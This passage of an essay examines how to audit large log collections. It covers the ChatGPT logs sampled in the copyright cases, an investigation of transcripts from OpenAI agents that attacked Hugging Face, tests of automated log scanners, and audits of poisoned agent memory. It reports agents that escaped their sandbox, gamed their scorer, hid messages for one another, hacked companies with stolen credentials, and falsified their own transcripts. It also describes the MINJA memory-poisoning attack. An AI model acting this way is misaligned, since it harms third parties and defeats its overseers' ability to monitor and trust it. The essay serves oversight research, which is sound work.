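People use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, manage their money and ask about their immigration status. The users in the sample were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI pointed out that its software removed names, contact details and other identifying details, but was not designed to remove private facts that do not identify anyone on their own, such as a medical history or a trading strategy. Several such facts together can still identify a person. In 2006 AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

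OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times produce its employees' logs from an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models. The Times had claimed a reporter's privilege over those logs, which ordinary users could not do. But users would not have needed the protection OpenAI sought if its anonymization had worked as well as the publishers assumed, and the publishers argued that OpenAI should not be allowed to call that lengthy process inadequate.

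The main precedent on OpenAI's side was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010). In that case, an appeals court overturned an order giving the SEC thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to relevant ones, and found a protective order insufficient. Stein distinguished the case because the government had recorded those calls secretly and possibly illegally, whereas ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. The distinction is fair, but the users had not chosen to share their conversations with the Times's lawyers.

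The publishers eventually received restricted access. According to OpenAI, they can search the whole sample but cannot copy or print anything not directly relevant to the case. This seems better for an outside audit of agent logs than either party's original position, because the auditor could run any search while private text would stay on the operator's computers unless it was relevant to the audit.

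Removing identifying details can also remove evidence. The publishers claim that ChatGPT stripped copyright information from their articles, and a program that masks names might delete a byline that an expert is looking for. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent used somebody else's account also needs to tell the accounts apart. An operator could replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Person 14", which would hide the person's identity but still show which entries refer to the same person.

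### Deleted logs and the further 88 million

The sample could include only conversations that still existed. In filings that Belanger describes, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats. According to the publishers, OpenAI's explanation was that there had been unusually few conversations around New Year.

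If the publishers are right, even a random sample of the surviving logs would underestimate copying. Suppose a third of one month's conversations are gone, and these were five times as likely as the rest to reproduce an article. The rate among the surviving conversations would be about 43% of the true rate. A larger sample of surviving conversations would reduce the margin of error but would not correct the underestimate.

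On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reciting protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang said she would give her reasons in a later opinion. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as "recently discovered" and reports that the parties would discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential settlement conference.

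With these logs, the publishers would have 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million they first asked a judge for. But the experts should not simply combine the two sets, because ChatGPT probably recited articles more often without the filter, and a combined rate would overstate how often it did so over the whole period. If the sets are otherwise similar, comparing their rates could show how well the filter worked.

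In July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their content. If true, this undermines OpenAI's original reason for offering a sample, which was that it could not readily search the logs. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied misrepresenting its ability to search and opposed sanctions that could bar it from relying on the 20 million conversations. In early November, the plaintiffs were still waiting for a ruling on fair use.

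## The audit of 1,300 agent transcripts after the Hugging Face attack

The logs in the copyright suits recorded what people had asked ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026, outside investigators searched the transcripts of OpenAI's agents after hundreds of those agents had attacked Hugging Face.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access. Many agents received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in a software store that OpenAI ran for its agents and found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day. About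 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators also explained how they had searched the records and what they might have missed, so readers can judge their report as they would a document review.

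### The collection and the cost

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word).

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free, and they took no payment from the company. That total includes the work on the message board and comes to about $300 per transcript. The Verizon review cost $8.50 per document.

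The investigators could work at this speed only because OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens each (OpenAI removed some exact figures from the report), one pass through all of them would take about 100 minutes at the old limit and 10 at the new one. OpenAI also switched off the filters that had interfered with the model's work on hacking material, a step the investigators call crucial.

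The copy of the message board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with a marker the agents used for their messages. Many of these were fragments of files, and the investigators reassembled them into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other 18.8 million entries were in effect a discard pile. The investigators examined it with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that it did not look like intentional communication. But even if a random sample of 3,000 of these entries contained no messages, the pile could still hold about 18,800, and the investigators had found only about 63,000 messages, not counting files.

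### Were the transcripts complete?

OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. The investigators didn't know how much of the attack these transcripts covered. But they had the message board, a second record of the same events, so they could pick messages at random and look for the agents that wrote them.

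On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages, excluding files. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to authors in the transcripts. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. In a larger check, it started with 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to authors in the transcripts. Because its search had missed some authors, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The closest parallel is the STAIRS test, in which keyword searches found about 20% of the relevant documents.

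Before the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. It collected 1,196, many of them already in the first set. The investigators drew another 100 random messages, this time on any subject. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and another six to a likely author.

The report gives the counts but no confidence intervals. Exact 95% intervals are as follows:

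| Check | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 285 transcripts, investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| First 285 transcripts, OpenAI's search of the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| First 285 transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| All 1,300 transcripts, exact action | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| All 1,300 transcripts, likely author | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95–100% |

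A sample of 15 messages was enough to show a serious gap, but not its size. After OpenAI doubled the count from three to six, that sample alone could no longer rule out that the transcripts covered most of the attack, though the larger sample could.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in the final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That is a fair reading of 99 out of 100, but the interval starts at 94.6%, so the sample doesn't quite establish it. They put the share of activity that the transcripts actually contain at a bit over 90%, because some transcripts end early and others lost a stretch when an agent's computer reset. A separate estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the activity is consistent with this. (Their breakdown of the 100 messages adds up to 101, probably because they listed one message from a background script under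 two headings.)

A more important limitation is that the test could not detect missing transcripts from agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the message board. OpenAI's broader search selected transcripts that mentioned the board, and the investigators tested the result with messages from the same board. The investigators also looked for other channels of communication and thought these carried only a small minority of the relevant messages, but nearly all the transcripts they searched came from agents that had used the main board. Roughly 100 of the first 285 transcripts did not turn up in the broader search. Some of these may have been irrelevant or from other dates, but they are a reason not to treat 99% as recall for the whole attack.

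The investigators almost published without the larger set. On 3 August they asked for broader data but said they could proceed without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying it would need substantially more time to collect everything. The investigators' next draft stated that the transcripts contained only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI checked and confirmed this, then invited them back.

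The investigators could point to a deficiency because they had a nearly complete copy of the board. Requesting parties in litigation usually have to point to one too, but few have a comparable record. An auditor of agent logs should therefore ask at the outset for a second record, such as network traffic or the files the agents changed, even if the main task is reading the transcripts.

### The twelve sweeps

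The investigators then ran twelve classifier sweeps over all the transcripts to find out what the agents had done and why. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that best showed one stated behaviour. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent running on the same model read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, consulted some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions for the investigators.

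| Behaviour sought | What the investigators reported |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack | About 700 agents |
| Communicating outside the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages on the board | Attempts, but no successes |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No major target except OpenAI; they read the analysis quickly |
| Joining large projects | They had no time to use much of the analysis |
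| Working in organized teams | They had no time to use much of the analysis |
| Helping other agents without clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | A few fairly weak examples |
| Evading automated security checks | Examples from an earlier sweep; they had no time to use much of the new analysis |
| Tampering with transcripts | At least 96 transcripts with falsified entries |
| Manipulating written reasoning to fool the scorer | No evidence |
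| Alerting humans to misconduct | 3 to 6 agents considered it, and none did it |

The investigators did not report recall for any of these sweeps. The 93% and 99% figures measure only whether the right transcripts were collected. A sweep could still miss relevant content in those transcripts.

They did find several things the sweeps had missed. The sweep for other channels missed one that turned up in the sweep for deleted messages. The sweep for tampering missed falsified entries by the agent that had started the message board. These examples show that recall was below 100%, but not by how much. If the tampering sweep caught 70% of the transcripts with falsified entries, the true number would be about 137, or 10.5% of the set instead of 7.4%.

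Such an error would matter little for some conclusions. If the sweep for agents that considered alerting humans found only half of them, the true number would be 6 to 12 out of about 1,300, which is still very few. But a single missed case would disprove the statement that none of them alerted anyone. The investigators are suitably careful about deception, saying that their searches can't rule out much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few.

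Definitions also affected the results. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Lawyers' results differ in a similar way depending on how broadly they read a request.

Some statements in the report are based on searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts, because the investigators often ran the classifier on samples of that size during their early visits. In one such search, they saw no agent that believed the attack was an intended part of its task. By the rule of three, finding no examples in 30 transcripts is compatible with a true share of up to 10%, or about 70 of the 700 attackers. The calculation holds only if the classifier missed nothing, and the sample came from the 285 transcripts that later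 proved incomplete.

To measure recall properly, someone would have to read a random sample without knowing the model's labels, as the Broiler Chicken order required of its expert. Whole transcripts are too long for this, since a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for one transcript of three million tokens. The investigators could instead have coded short passages, such as 1,000 of 500 words each, which would have taken about 33 hours to read. That would have given a rough check on common behaviour, such as taking part in the attack, but would have been nearly useless for rare behaviour, such as considering whether to tell a human.

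The investigators did validate another product of their AI assistants, a method for estimating when each action took place. The transcripts recorded only roughly when each run began and ended. To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times from it, one by one, and compared its estimates with them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test favoured parts of the transcripts where times were easier to estimate. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions as a further check. The investigators had no comparable check on the sweeps, where the right answers were unknown.

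### When the reader can't be trusted

The investigators used AI assistants because the transcripts were too long to read. They could read only what the assistants flagged, plus a small selection of other passages. The assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to follow, and the most important findings were often not near the top. The analysis was also too long to check closely, since reading a thousand pages at two minutes each would take 33 hours.

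The investigators discovered some errors late. An assistant left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another assistant reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators let an assistant search for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up when checked, though it found some useful examples of conflict between agents. The investigators expect they missed other errors.

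The model also tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The assistant that summarized the episode did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked another assistant to review the summary, it replied that the summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

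A lawyer can correct a reviewer's random mistakes by having someone else read the same document. This works less well when both readers run on the same model and excuse the same behavior by the agents. The investigators warn that in their anecdotes they may have described the agents too charitably, or made them seem more impressive and better organized than they were.

The investigators' account of the agents' motives also depends on this model. They used it to label 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to inspect these labels in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The scorer may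 well have been the main motive, but the percentages come from a model that nobody had tested on this question.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. It ran 122 of the 1,196 agents in the broader set, and some of those 122 had knowingly helped others break the rules. The investigators saw no lie from it, but they say they can't rule one out and were not confident they would have recognized one. They add that reading about agents working together might have made it more inclined to protect those agents.

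Litigants face a mild version of this problem when a producing party's own lawyers review its documents. Those lawyers sign their names and risk sanctions, which don't deter a model. A second reading by another company's model would have offered some protection. OpenAI might have objected to giving confidential transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could have run an openly available model on OpenAI's own computers. Even if that model had read only 130 of the transcripts, disagreements between the two models would have given the investigators a better idea of where to look.

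### Records altered by the agents

Agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. An earlier sweep for deception missed this. The investigators discovered it only on their third visit, when they followed up that sweep and then ran a sweep specifically for falsified entries. An audit based on the first two visits would have treated these transcripts as accurate.

The falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that they had falsified records to mislead an audit. But obvious falsifications are easier to find than subtle ones, so finding only obvious ones is weak evidence that there were no subtle ones. The investigators also argue that if agents had managed to hide their tampering completely, there would probably have been some partly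 successful attempts too. They looked for these and found none. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the agents improved gradually and the sweeps would have caught the partly successful attempts.

If an agent replaces the record of a forbidden action with a harmless one, even a perfect reader will mark the transcript as clean. The usual measures of a search don't detect this kind of failure because they cover only what the transcripts contain. An audit can have 100% recall and still miss the action.

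The message board could have had the same weakness. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators found failed attempts to delete messages and thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly. But they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, when agents would have had the best opportunity to change it.

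Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity for more ordinary reasons, such as resets. An operator can reduce both problems by immediately copying each new entry to a place that no agent can reach. An auditor who arrives after an incident can only check the surviving records against one another for contradictions.

### Could people have done it without AI?

Wijk and colleagues respond to these criticisms of their method by saying that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They admit that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors the model made. Better prompts helped somewhat during the investigation, but the researchers remain less sure of their account than they would be for a simpler incident.

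They are clearly right that people could not have read the transcripts in six days. At three million tokens each, the transcripts would contain about 2.9 billion words, and reading them once would take about 195,000 hours. A large company could still do it if it had to. Verizon's 225 attorneys, working 16 hours a day, would need about eight weeks. At what Verizon paid per hour of review, the work would cost roughly $6 million, or 15 times what the model cost. The readers would also need to understand hacking and the agents' shorthand, so the cost would probably be much higher.

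Time therefore limited the investigators more than money did. With two more weeks, they could have tested the sweeps and read the analysis they had to skip. They had originally expected to spend only two days at OpenAI.

### The terms of access

OpenAI calls the work an independent investigation, but critics have disputed the label. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on the seven questions to be investigated, which excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Discovery in litigation can also be limited to certain people and dates, but a court can overrule the producing party's choice of limits.

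The access also fell short of what METR had asked for in a proposal published shortly before the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the proposal's requirements, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. The investigators spoke at some length with nine researchers and eventually received most of the relevant transcripts. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

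OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. The investigators state that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Outsiders have to trust this statement, just as they have to trust Redgrave's account of the prompts it keeps confidential.

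Critics also point out that METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. The investigators acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data when asked. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time after they had shown that its selection was incomplete. A company determined to hide the facts would probably not have done that, but OpenAI was under no obligation to invite them back.

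Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own account, published the same day, omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. The investigators summarize the prompt, writing that OpenAI told the agents to use only one specified vulnerability. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

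Some critics want investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as air-crash investigators, with legislation to compel companies if necessary. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publication would let other people repeat the searches, if they could afford the model time, but a company would first have to remove stolen credentials and working attack methods. European law already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only after a model is on the market. The research model behind most of this attack was never put on the market.

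## Tests of automated readers on agent logs and memory stores

The Hugging Face investigators did not measure how much each of their classifier sweeps missed. Other researchers have checked automated readers against people's labels. Some readers made almost no mistakes, but one found only 17% of what people found. The best result was for a behaviour that was common and fairly easy to recognize. An auditor of a memory store may be looking for something much rarer, and the sampling that courts accept was not designed for that.

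### A scanner for refusals

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a general method for searching agent logs. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, METR and several other organizations. They use "scanner" for any automated way of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with written instructions. The steps are:

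1. Decide what question the logs should answer.
2. Collect the logs in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the question into specific signs that a reader can look for.
5. Build a scanner for those signs.
6. Compare the scanner's labels with people's labels.
7. Use the results, either to flag individual logs or for statistics.

In their example, models had done unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models lacked the skill or something else had gone wrong. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts from a set of 1,247 and found agents that had called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals. But the models refused in many different ways, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword, which was also why the STAIRS searches had failed.

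The researchers then had a language model read each whole transcript and choose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent refused at first but then made real progress), indirect refusal (it avoided the task without saying so) or critical refusal (it never tried). They tested the scanner on ten transcripts and then on ten more. Sometimes the model started working on the hacking challenge instead of labeling the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt. They also had the model cite the messages it relied on, because models sometimes report content that a transcript doesn't contain.

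For the sixth step, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner's F1 score was 0.998 for whether the agent had refused, and it chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. (The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and credits Sonnet 4 with the scores in the next, so it isn't clear which model earned them.)

These are excellent scores, but they depend on how common refusals were. If the researchers calculated F1 for refusals in the usual way, a score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts means that the scanner made only one error and that at least 200 of the transcripts were refusals. That is good evidence that the scanner finds refusals but weaker evidence that it avoids false alarms, because at most 200 transcripts could have produced one. By the rule of three, even no false alarms in 200 transcripts would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%,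 or 150,000 false alarms in a collection of 10 million.

The test was also less independent than the checks in the Broiler Chicken order. Dubois and colleagues recommend that labellers not see the scanner's output and that several people label anything subjective. They used one researcher to do the labelling because they considered refusals relatively objective. After looking at the results, they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, then tested the new version on the same labelled set. They say the change helped, but a scanner will usually look better on examples its designers have already used to improve it.

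Dubois and colleagues also advise anyone whose scanner reports only its hits to sample the logs it did not flag, as lawyers sample the documents discarded in a review. They list as open questions how large the labelled set should be and how much accuracy falls as transcripts get longer.

### A harder test on benchmark flaws

Two of the same researchers took part in a harder test three months later. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to measure what models can do. They wrote scanners for four flaws that could make a score misleading: the agent could get at the answer, its tools were broken, it could pass by guessing, or the task did not make the required answer format clear.

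GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts with the same instructions and rated each flaw from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a flag. Five people then made 742 checks on transcripts from benchmarks or tasks that the researchers had not used to develop the scanners.

| Flaw | Cases people confirmed | GPT-5.4 recall (95% interval) | GPT-5.4 precision | Sonnet 4.6 recall (95% interval) | Sonnet 4.6 precision |
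|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 39% | 42% (33–53%) | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 37% | 45% (27–70%) | 31% |
| Passing by guessing | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 62% | 44% (29–64%) | 69% |
| Broken tools | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 16% | 17% (0–46%) | 12% |

F1 ranged from 0.14 to 0.74, far below the refusal scanner's 0.998. The intervals are wide because the reviewers confirmed so few cases. Mohl and colleagues had wanted about 100 confirmed cases to estimate a scanner's recall. They calculated that if one transcript in ten had a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

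Many of the false alarms came from missing background. In one benchmark, agents must install their own software before they can reproduce a published study. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a broken tool, although the designers had left it out on purpose. In a customer-service benchmark, it flagged ordinary conversation as leaked answers. A lawyer briefed on the case would probably not make the equivalent mistake, and better instructions might have prevented some of the false alarms. Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize either model's performance.

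The scanners found real problems that people might have missed. In one coding task, the agent searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it, including the explanatory comments. When the researchers counted a flag from either of the two models, recall for unclear answer formats rose to 61%, though precision was slightly lower than with either model alone.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transect* that agreement between models shows only that a judgment is stable, and that checking whether it is correct usually requires an expert's validated judgment. They also warn that analysts can reach different findings through reasonable choices of model, instructions and unit of analysis. In the benchmark test, for example, the choice of model alone moved recall for guessing from 44% to 93%. Expert judgments are expensive to get for long runs. The run that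 Pilditch and colleagues analysed contained almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from helper agents to which the main agent had delegated work.

In the benchmark test, the human reviewers could see the scanners' output while they checked the transcripts, which the Broiler Chicken order would not have allowed. This probably raised measured recall, so the scanners' true recall may be lower than the figures in the table.

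### Tracing harm back to a memory entry

Unlike an audit of logs, which examines what an agent did, an audit of a memory store examines what the stored text could make the agent do. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to trace an agent's harmful action back to the memory entries responsible. They tested their method on an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker has no direct access to the store but talks to the agent in ways that lead it to save harmful records.

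In one version, the saved records led the agent to give the wrong letter in multiple-choice questions containing the word "food". In the other, they steered an online shopping agent that had been asked for a toothbrush towards one particular product, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought it.

MemAudit gives each entry two scores. For the first, the auditor removes one entry that the agent had retrieved, runs the agent again and sees whether the harm disappears:

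influence = harm in the original run − harm in the run without the entry.

In these tests harm was either 1 or 0, so an entry scored 1 if removing it prevented the harm. The auditor added up the scores over all the harmful runs.

The second score measures how oddly an entry sits among others on similar subjects. A language model trained to recognize contradictions compares the entry with each of its neighbours, and

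oddness = the sum, over all neighbours, of contradiction × similarity.

An entry that contradicts others on almost the same subject therefore scores highest. The auditor puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

suspicion = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × oddness.

The auditor then deletes the most suspicious entries. Tan and colleagues did this with three models and reran the same tasks.

| Task | Share of the store that was poisoned | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
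|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20% | GPT-4o | 70% | 0% |
| Questions | 20% | GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 0% |
| Questions | 20% | DeepSeek | 70% | 10% |
| Shopping | 15% | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% |
| Shopping | 15% | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 0% |
| Shopping | 15% | DeepSeek | 80% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of entries at random did not help. It left attack success at 74% on the questions with GPT-4o. Deleting entries by their influence score alone lowered attack success to 32%, and deleting them by their oddness score alone lowered it to 46%, so the method needed both scores.

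The audit stopped working when more of the store was poisoned. With 25% poisoned, the attack on GPT-4o's answers still succeeded 60% of the time after the audit, and with 24% poisoned, the shopping attacks succeeded 80% to 87% of the time. Judging from the formulas, there may be two reasons. If two poisoned entries can each cause the harm, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get an influence score of 0. Poisoned entries also look less odd when they agree with one another.

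The weights may not suit other stores either. Tan and colleagues report results for four settings on these tasks. On the questions with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded with a weight of 0.6 on influence, but 34% succeeded at 0.4 and 29% at 0.8. Because the results vary so much with the weight, it is doubtful that 0.6 would be the best choice elsewhere. The paper gives the poisoned share of each store but not the number of entries, so it is also unclear how well the method would work with millions of entries.

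Tan and colleagues say plainly that MemAudit can't address failures that nobody has detected, and this is its most important limit for an auditor. If no harmful run has retrieved an entry, the entry's influence score is 0, and MemAudit can detect it only if it looks odd.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding suspect memory entries without waiting for them to cause harm. An agent usually finds entries by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The method adds a little random noise to every list, looks for entries that the noise affects unusually badly, and gradually makes the agent less likely to retrieve them. The paper reports that this cut the success of one kind of poisoning attack by more than 95%.

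Searching for unusual entries is harder in a large store because so many harmless entries are unusual. Tan and colleagues suggest treating an oddness score more than two standard deviations above the average as anomalous. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of entries would score above that threshold even if none were poisoned. In a store of 10 million, someone would have to check about 230,000 entries. A true correction, such as a note that a customer has moved, would also contradict older entries on the same subject.

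### A store with 100 harmful entries

Suppose a company's agents have saved 10 million memory entries, and 100 of these could lead an agent to do serious damage, though nobody has noticed any harm yet. An auditor following the protocol in *Da Silva Moore* would begin with a random sample of 2,399 entries. The sample would contain 0.024 harmful entries on average, so about 98% of such samples would contain none.

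Now suppose a language model searches the whole store and finds 90 of the 100, which is better than most of the scanners in the benchmark test. The auditor draws 2,399 entries from those the model discarded and finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the discards could still contain about 12,500 harmful entries. The search really had a recall of 90%, but the sample supports only the claim that recall was at least

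90 ÷ (90 + 12,500), or 0.7%.

A larger sample helps slowly. If an auditor draws n entries at random from N, of which h are harmful, the chance of drawing no harmful entry is about

(1 − n/N)ʰ.

If 100 of 10 million entries are harmful, an auditor has to read a random sample of about 295,000 to reduce the chance of finding none to 5%. At 100 entries an hour, reading them would take nearly 3,000 hours. The auditor could expect to find about three harmful entries, which is enough to show that the store has a problem but far too few to measure anything about it.

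Measuring recall to within 5 percentage points normally takes about 385 known harmful entries. Because this store has only 100, finding 80 would be enough, but an auditor sampling at random would have to read about 8 million entries to find them. In the first section's example, where prevalence was 1%, reading about 38,500 documents was enough. Litigants can often measure recall this way because responsive documents are seldom much rarer than that, but the harmful entries in this store are 1,000 times rarer.

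### Sampling where the risk is highest

The obvious remedy is to read more of the entries that look dangerous. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broad scanner first and having people review what it flags. The auditor can also read a smaller sample of the rest and weight the results, as S-CAL does.

Mohl and colleagues sampled in this way, aiming to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. Among the transcripts people checked for unclear answer formats, GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases, an apparent recall of 70%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represented many more that nobody had checked, and weighting for this reduced the estimated recall to 25%.

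Suppose a model gives every entry in the invented store a risk score, and 80 of the 100 harmful entries are among the 10,000 with the highest scores. The auditor reads all 10,000 and finds the 80. This is a good use of her time, since 10,000 entries chosen at random would probably have contained no harmful ones.

She still has to draw another 10,000 entries from the remaining 9,990,000 to find out what the model missed. The remaining entries include the other 20 harmful ones, so there is a 98% chance that she finds none and estimates recall at 100%. If she finds one, it counts as 999 and her estimate falls to about 7%. True recall is 80%, so neither estimate is close. The 100% estimate is more dangerous because she might report it without its lower limit, which is only about 2.6%.

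Risk scores therefore help an auditor find harmful entries, but they are much less useful for estimating how many remain. An attacker who knows roughly how the scoring works can also write harmful entries that score low, and the auditor reads low-scoring entries least.

### Planting known entries

An auditor who can't find enough harmful entries to test a search can write some and add them to a copy of the store. She then runs the search without telling the searchers which entries she planted, and counts how many they find. With 385 planted entries, she can estimate recall to within 5 percentage points, however rare the real ones are. If she plants 59 and the search finds all of them, she can be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of entries like those.

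Realistic test transcripts are hard to produce. Mohl and colleagues had few natural flaws to work with, so they created some by altering tasks and prompts. In one set, they gave every agent access to the correct solution, but the transcripts rarely showed this clearly. The agents often did the work honestly anyway, and sometimes failed. In other cases, the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, for example by announcing it or by running a forbidden web search. The scanners flagged nearly all of these transcripts, which the researchers considered much less realistic.

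The researchers used the artificial cases only to develop the scanners and left them out of the final scores. This was the right decision, because testing the scanners only on agents that announced their cheating would have produced recall close to 100%. On natural cases of access to the answer, recall was 70% for one model and 42% for the other.

Planted entries are more reliable for showing that a search is bad than that it is good. A search that misses half of the fairly obvious ones will probably miss at least half of the subtle ones. But if it finds every planted entry, the auditor learns only that it can recognize the kinds of harm she thought of.

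She could make the test more realistic by running an attack such as MINJA on a test copy of the memory store and letting the agent write the harmful records. These would at least resemble the agent's other entries in style and format. She should not plant anything in the working store, where an agent might retrieve a test entry and act on it.

### What a coverage audit can prove

In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work out how much reading it takes to show that a search missed very little. They study any process in which a first search decides what people will look at later, and they name legal review as one of the most closely related processes.

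They first prove that reading only the entries a search selected can't put a useful limit on how many harmful entries it missed. The selected entries from two stores could be identical even if the discards contain no harmful entries in one store and thousands in the other, so an auditor has to sample the discards to distinguish them.

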